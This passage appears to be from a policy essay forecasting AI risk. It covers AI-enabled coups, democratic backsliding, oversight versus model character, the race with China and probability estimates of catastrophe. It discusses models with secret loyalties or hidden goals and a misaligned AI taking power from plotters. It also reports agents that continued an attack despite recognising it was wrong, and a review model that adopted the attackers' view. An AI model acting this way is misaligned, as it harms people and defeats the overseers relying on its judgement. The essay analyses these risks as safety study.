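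Allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. An agency might break no law by buying location records for millions of Americans and having AI search them for people who regularly attend protests. Congress could outlaw this, and the surveillance ban in Anthropic's contract would then matter much less. Until it does, the ban prohibits surveillance that voters have never clearly approved.

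The defenders' argument also doesn't justify everything the government did. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, so it could have ended the contract and bought another model. The government went much further by forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. A company that may lose unrelated customers for refusing the government is in a similar position to an official who would lose a pension for resigning.

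One company's refusal is a weak check on the government, even if the government doesn't punish the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's hidden loyalties could control them all. Having several suppliers protects well against a disloyal one, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that objects.

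Refusal is also much less effective when people see it as partisan. *Have we already lost?* calls the designation a failed negotiating tactic. One reader replied that conservatives might have defended Anthropic if it had publicly opposed racial bias in AI models earlier. Instead, many assumed that a hostile company was getting what it deserved. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd usually has more credibility, because few people see the army as part of the opposition.

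The department wanted permission to do whatever the law allowed, but the dispute doesn't show that it planned mass surveillance or meant to deploy unsupervised weapons. The evidence of democratic backsliding is the government's treatment of a critic, which the courts have partly restrained.

### Are the limits on the US government holding?

Three organisations that rate democracy lowered their scores for the United States after Trump returned to office in January 2025: V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden; Freedom House, an American nonprofit; and Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists.

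| Organisation | Who decides | Change in the US score |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Several experts on each question, with a statistical model to combine their answers | Liberal democracy index down 24% from 2024 to 2025 |
| Freedom House | Analysts and outside advisers, who score 25 questions | From 84 to 81 out of 100, from 2024 to 2025 |
| Bright Line Watch | Hundreds of political scientists, who each give an overall score | From 67 to 55 out of 100, from November 2024 to February 2025 |

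The ratings fell by different amounts because they measure different things. V-Dem, whose index gives a lot of weight to whether the legislature and courts restrain the executive, no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. Its scores for American elections barely changed, though there was no national election to judge in 2025. Freedom House's rating includes many personal freedoms, such as the freedom to choose where to live, which can remain intact even if a president weakens Congress.

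All three depend on opinion, and critics suspect that the experts have become more pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Researchers at V-Dem replied that such facts miss the subtler methods modern governments use, such as pressuring judges and broadcasters while still holding elections. They also tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found little. The critics' point is probably more serious for a single overall score, like Bright Line Watch's, than for V-Dem's detailed questions. But American academics mostly oppose Trump, and no statistical model can fully correct for a view that nearly all the experts share.

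The November 2026 midterm elections are the kind of evidence that Little and Meng prefer. The elections went ahead, and Lotz reported afterwards that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. A government that had escaped its voters' control could have prevented that. An opposition that holds a chamber of Congress can demand documents, question officials under oath and refuse to fund a surveillance programme.

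The courts provide more mixed evidence. Lin ruled against the president and the defence secretary on most of Anthropic's claims, but the appeals court deferred to them. Her final judgment came six months after the announcements, but several agencies had cut off Claude on the first day. Six months is quick for a lawsuit, but it would be a long time for someone trying to stop an automated campaign of audits before an election.

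These ratings and elections show how strong the limits that AI would have to overcome are, but they don't measure what AI has done to democracy. American limits in late 2026 look weaker than two years earlier but are still working. The main check in question, officials who can refuse orders, remains because AI can't yet do most of their jobs. The midterms are therefore only weak evidence about an election held when AI can do those jobs.

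### Would such a plot stay secret?

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he has tried to imagine how an AI company's leaders would seize power and can't find a plausible way. The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from security staff, whose job includes noticing unauthorised changes to a model. He compares this to a hospital director asking doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors, a kind of plot that is rare because almost any doctor could expose it.

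The comparison is convincing for a company whose staff do most of the work. It gets weaker as AI takes over research, monitoring and security, because people in these jobs might notice a plot. Using the earlier example, if a plot needs 50 people today and 5 in a few years, its chance of staying secret rises from 36% to 90%. Companies could prevent this by requiring several people in different departments to approve any change to a model's loyalties, and by keeping records that no single executive can delete.

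Alexander finds a government plot "scarier", although he thinks Americans would have many chances to learn of it and stop it. Governments have legal powers to keep secrets, and their staff are used to not asking questions. They also control armed forces, so the public might learn of the plot and still be unable to stop it. But automating a large country's police and army would take time, and people would see it happening. They might have years of warning if robots spread slowly, but much of what a government needs for quieter repression is office work, which AI is learning first.

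### Is oversight more important than character?

AI developers could train their models to refuse to help with a power grab. Barak thinks models should have good character, but he says relying on it to prevent a dictatorship is "doomed to fail". He would rather have AI help people watch the government.

His first reason is that a model would need too much independence. He thinks Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American mass surveillance left civil liberties better off, but he doesn't want an AI to decide for itself which secrets to publish. Second, a model often can't tell what larger operation it is part of. A human analyst can go home, read the news and realise that all the week's targets were journalists, while a model in a secure facility may see only one file. Finally, armed forces want predictable systems, so they will press companies for versions that refuse less.

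The July attack on Hugging Face supports his doubts, since the agents occasionally recognized that it was wrong but rarely stopped when they did. There is also pressure for fewer refusals. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection that its commercial policy did not.

But Barak's first reason applies much more to a model that acts than to one that refuses. A model can refuse to write an order for the arrest of judges without leaking anything or understanding politics as a whole. Its refusal would work like the commanders' refusal in Seoul, at the moment it was needed. *AI-enabled coups* recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and adopting rules that forbid them to help with coups. Those rules could cover the most blatant orders, which a model is likely to recognise even with little context.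 They would be much less useful against a list of 200 tax audits that each look reasonable.

For the tax audits, Barak's approach is better. An AI monitor could read and compare every file, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing in a large volume of documents. It could also see more classified material than a human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Barak wants legislators, judges, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models for this purpose. Restrictions on access to frontier AI would make that harder.

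Oversight only works if somebody gives the monitor access and acts on what it finds, a weakness that Barak says less about. In January 2025, Trump fired around 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. An excellent monitor is of little use if the president can dismiss the person who reads its reports. For oversight to survive such a dismissal, the monitor would also have to report to Congress or a court, under a law that the executive couldn't change alone.

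A government could also misuse AI monitors that were built to prevent misuse. Barak proposes having AI monitors read private conversations with models to catch people who use AI to build cyberweapons or bioweapons. Strict rules would limit what the monitors can report, and no human would have access to the conversations. A government that gained control of those rules could use the same monitors to find dissidents. The system would then be far better at surveillance than any in the Chinese studies, because people tell chatbots things they would never say in front of a camera.

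Barak is therefore probably right that oversight matters more against gradual democratic decline, where each step looks legal. In a sudden coup, inspectors may have no time to act, and whether the machines obey may matter more. Developers can also already train models to refuse, while effective oversight requires new laws from the institutions that Barak says are furthest behind.

### When is backsliding an AI safety problem?

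A secret loyalty is a form of misalignment, so the same tests could catch both a model that secretly serves someone and a model with hidden goals of its own. A power grab could also turn into a loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and can't easily call on other humans to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take over from the plotters with very little resistance.

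Gradual democratic backsliding makes AI safety harder less directly. If the government punishes critics, employees are less likely to report a dangerous model and companies are less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A legislature that can't question the executive also can't check how it uses its most powerful AI systems. Barak thinks voters would force a democratic government to respond if AI destroyed the value of most people's work, but that protection also depends on elections continuing.

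In other cases, AI could harm democracy without being misaligned. If a tax agency used a perfectly obedient AI to harass the opposition's donors, the damage to democracy would be severe. Better alignment to its users' wishes might even increase the harm, since a government like this wants a system that never misunderstands an order or hesitates.

Such a case should count for more in a forecast for the 2020s if people could no longer undo it. In 2023, Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the independence of the courts. They could do so because officials counted the votes honestly and the police and army accepted the result. If AI replaced those officials, police and soldiers and obeyed only the people in power, a similar government could stay in office permanently. This could happen without the AI ever disobeying its instructions.

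## How do the three pressures combine?

The three pressures affect one another, so adding them up as if they were unrelated can make the odds look better or worse than they are. Fear of China can make politicians reluctant to restrain AI companies, and a race between companies can tempt a government to merge them into one project that a few people control. Other links reduce the danger. For example, several strong companies are harder for one person to control than a single one.

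### Fear of China as an argument against safety rules

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

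The argument has since attracted a lot of funding. In 2025, the American Edge Project, a policy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Fifteen months later, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The argument hasn't stopped all regulation, since California and New York have both passed AI safety laws.

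### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would add to the cost of training an AI model. The main American proposals at the time required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they found. Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise this to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

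Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. Losing 2% would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8. If the lead depends only on computing power, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, the share of the lead lost is:

log(1.02) / log(10) = 0.9%

That is three to six days, and decisions about chips matter far more. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If the United States allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, it would add about twice as much. Yet some prominent opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also wanted looser chip controls.

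Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would shorten the US lead over China. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft also keep out Chinese spies, and tracking where AI chips go would make smuggling them harder. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would frighten the government into much harsher ones.

The writer Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* but thinks they miss the main burden. He notes that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the company by much more than that. He also expects rules to grow over time, as financial rules did after 2008. In the post's comments, Alexander replied that his 1% already included a tenfold allowance for this kind of friction. Krishnan answered that friction limits how fast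 an organisation can move, rather than acting as a tax.

The distinction matters because working more slowly causes a delay that keeps growing. A company that spends 1% of each training budget on tests will always be a few days behind where it could have been, but one that works 5% more slowly loses another 18 days every year. Neither writer has measured how much safety rules slow a developer down. Krishnan also had Claude simulate 1,024 possible futures, and in the result that Alexander discusses, regulation was slightly harmful on average. Alexander asked whether the simulation gave a 1–2% slowdown as much weight as human extinction. If it did, its average would not reflect the main purpose of the rules, which is to prevent rare but terrible outcomes.

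Some safety measures now in use or proposed would use up far more of the US lead than the ones Alexander counted. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack takes about 20% extra computing power. By the formula above, that would use up 8% of the lead, or one to two months if the lead is as long as Alexander estimates. A 90-day version of Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period could use up 45 days of a lead that may be only two or three months. Alexander left a pause out of his calculation because most of its supporters want China to join. So fear of China is a weak argument against testing and disclosure, but a much stronger one against a long slowdown by the United States alone.

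### Does winning require concentrating power?

The US government could move the leading companies' work into one secure project, either to beat China or to protect the best models from spies. This would end the race between American companies, and race models mostly predict that having fewer competitors leads to less risk-taking. But it would also give a handful of officials and executives exclusive access to the strongest systems, under secrecy rules that kept out journalists and most legislators. *AI-enabled coups* describes such exclusive access as one route to a coup.

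The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Amodei's view that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He is most worried about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that advises rulers on strategy. This limit would be hard to keep in a race. If China built autonomous swarms, American generals would call their own swarms a defence against China's. The Defense Department has already tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on such limits.

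Slowing AI down can concentrate power too. Boaz Barak warns in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that very intrusive inspections would give the inspectors a lot of control. A pause could also protect whichever companies are ahead when it starts, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete even harder for customers before development resumed. But a slowdown doesn't have to be secretive. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, includes complete transparency about research and wide access to AI.

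### Restricting or spreading access

Barak thinks that many choices about AI come down to whether to restrict access to the best models or spread it widely. Each option reduces some dangers and increases others:

| Danger | If few people have access | If many people have access |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Attackers find it harder to get expert help | More people can get dangerous advice |
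| Cyberattacks | Attackers lose a tool, but so do hospitals and small firms | Defenders can fix their software, though attackers may move first |
| Abuse of power | A few people gain a large advantage over everyone else | Courts, journalists and voters can check what the government does |
| Unnoticed failures | Fewer outsiders see how the models behave | Millions of users can find faults, and more people are exposed to them |

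In cybersecurity, Barak expects wide access to AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and customers pay for new features. If AI makes programming cheap, companies can afford both security and new features, and a small hospital can have software monitoring its network all night.

Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, but information may be the main obstacle. Vaccines also take much longer to distribute than software updates. Publicly available models keep improving, so Barak thinks restrictions can only buy time. Governments should use that time to detect outbreaks earlier, prepare vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

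Barak also argues that a company can deter attackers by monitoring how its model is used, without shutting everyone out. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well ask an American model for help, but he has good reason not to try if the request might expose the whole operation. This works only while the company runs the model itself, because nobody can monitor a copy that the officer has downloaded.

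Barak wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable dangers. He argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, a company should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that behaves perfectly for trained officials can still help a criminal who knows what to ask. Barak also works for a company that profits from wide access. But companies can combine restricted and wide access over time, as Anthropic did by giving selected partners early access to Mythos.

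### Adding up three risks

Suppose that each of the three pressures has a 20% chance of causing a permanently bad outcome. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

If each of the three disasters has a 20% chance of happening and they only happen together, the chance of avoiding all three and getting a good outcome is 80%. If no two ever happen together, that chance falls to 40%. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

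| How the risks are related | Good outcome, 20% each | Good outcome, 25% each | Risk per pressure that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Independent | 51% | 42% | 21% |
| Never together | 40% | 25% | 17% |

For the same individual risks, a good outcome is more likely when the risks overlap, because more of the bad outcomes fall in the same futures. For example, a future in which a race with China ends in nuclear war is bad whether or not a president was also about to cancel elections. Two people who agree on every individual risk could therefore disagree about whether a good outcome is more likely than not.

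But this is true only if the individual risks stay the same, and they don't when one pressure makes another worse. Suppose there is an even chance that the rivalry with China becomes severe. If it does, Washington drops its safety rules and gives itself emergency powers, so the risks from company competition and from a power grab both rise from 20% to 40%. For simplicity, the direct risk from the rivalry stays at 20%. The chance of a good outcome is then:

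- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% if the rivalry stays mild
- 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 29% if it becomes severe
- 40% on average

The two affected risks now average 30% each. If they had reached 30% for unrelated reasons, the chance of a good outcome would be 39% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). So the higher risks lower the chance of a good outcome by 12 percentage points, and the overlap adds back about one.

This correction is appropriate only if the original 20% left out how rivalry with China affects companies. Otherwise, it counts that effect twice. Alexander's overall estimate of 56% avoids part of this problem because his second risk applies only to futures in which the first did not occur.

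Lowering one risk can also raise another. For example, merging the companies could make a disaster from competition less likely but a power grab more likely. Such a trade-off makes the two disasters less likely to occur together, so the chance of avoiding both could be lower than if they were independent, even if the average risk of each stayed the same.

### Must everything go right, or everything go wrong?

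The calculation with three pressures assumes that a good outcome requires people to avoid every danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite assumption, that AI destroys humanity only if every protection fails. They describe four layers of protection and the main difficulty with each:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, make this doubtful.
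- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. But every country and company has a reason to continue while others stop.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Its goals could still conflict with people's, especially if resources are scarce or people try to control it.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. As AI becomes more powerful, this has to work almost perfectly.

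To find the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that the layers fail, assuming each time that the earlier layers have already failed. They give five examples of what different people might believe:

| View | Plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
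| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that someone who is 80% sure AI will never become extremely powerful must still think alignment and oversight have a combined 75% chance of success to keep the risk at 5% (0.2 × 0.25).

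Cappelen and colleagues make these estimates for the next few thousand years, whereas in a forecast for the 2020s a technical plateau has to last only until the end of 2029. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes AI that merely holds political power, and would also exclude many dictatorships that people run with AI's help. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that it omits a future in which humanity survives but lives badly, a possibility raised in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025).

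Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries are restrained partly by the harm their rivals could do to them, and people might be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI.

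### How splitting an event changes the estimate

Suppose someone can't judge whether any of four steps will go right and gives each a 50% chance. The chance that AI destroys humanity is then 94% if survival requires all four to go right, but 6% if destruction requires all four to go wrong. The person knows equally little in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how they set up the problem.

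Splitting makes an event look too unlikely when people treat related steps as independent, or hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, even if the first few would make the rest almost certain. Splitting can also make disaster look too likely. If someone adds two more pressures at 20% each to the original three, the chance of a good outcome falls from 51% to 33%. That is reasonable if the added dangers are new, but if someone has only divided one of the original pressures into two independent parts, each part should get about 11%, so that together they still make 20%.

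*AI Survival Stories* may overstate the risk because it can't list every way to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, therefore treats its result as an upper bound. The more traditional method lists the steps that would lead to disaster. It can miss other routes to disaster, so he treats its result as a lower bound. He recommends using both methods. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that their list of ways to survive leaves out much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might not. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but the list includes most of the likely ones.

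*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how much unknown ways to survive could matter. Adding one more layer with a 50% chance of success lowers the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 3.1%. Adding four such layers instead lowers it to 0.4%, and nobody knows how many to add.

Dung's main example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AIs, where the aligned ones restrain the others. This matters for deciding whether to centralise development. If each system has a 60% chance of being aligned, then with only one system, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. With many that bargain peacefully, people might end up with about 60% of the world's resources, which is better than a 40% chance of losing everything. But Cappelen and colleagues, who suggest this kind of comparison, warn that the AIs might fight instead, that a few misaligned ones could destroy humanity, and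 that aligning a system might also weaken it. They find it hard to say which world would be safer.

The layers can also depend on each other in ways that make the risk higher. Grossi points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the overseers are aligned. If half the chance of successful oversight depends on this, oversight has only a 25% chance of working after alignment has failed. The moderate optimist's risk then rises by half:

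0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

METR saw a small version of this problem when the model it used to review the Hugging Face attack adopted the attackers' point of view. Dung's upper bound is therefore reliable only if the forecaster has allowed for such connections.

Trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. Grossi imagines a warning shot that leads governments to cut off AI research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, people will have only outdated methods for controlling it. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology. They don't think anyone should cause or welcome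 accidents, but they want safety advocates to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens.

The three pressures can weaken several layers at once. Rivalry with China makes a ban less likely, hurried companies have less time for alignment, and a government that has escaped its limits can dismiss the people responsible for oversight. Suppose the moderate optimist lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 20%, and the chances for alignment and oversight from 50% to 40%. The risk of destruction more than doubles:

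0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4%

If an agreement between the companies restored the chances for alignment and oversight to 50%, the risk would fall to 10%, even if the rivalry with China continued.
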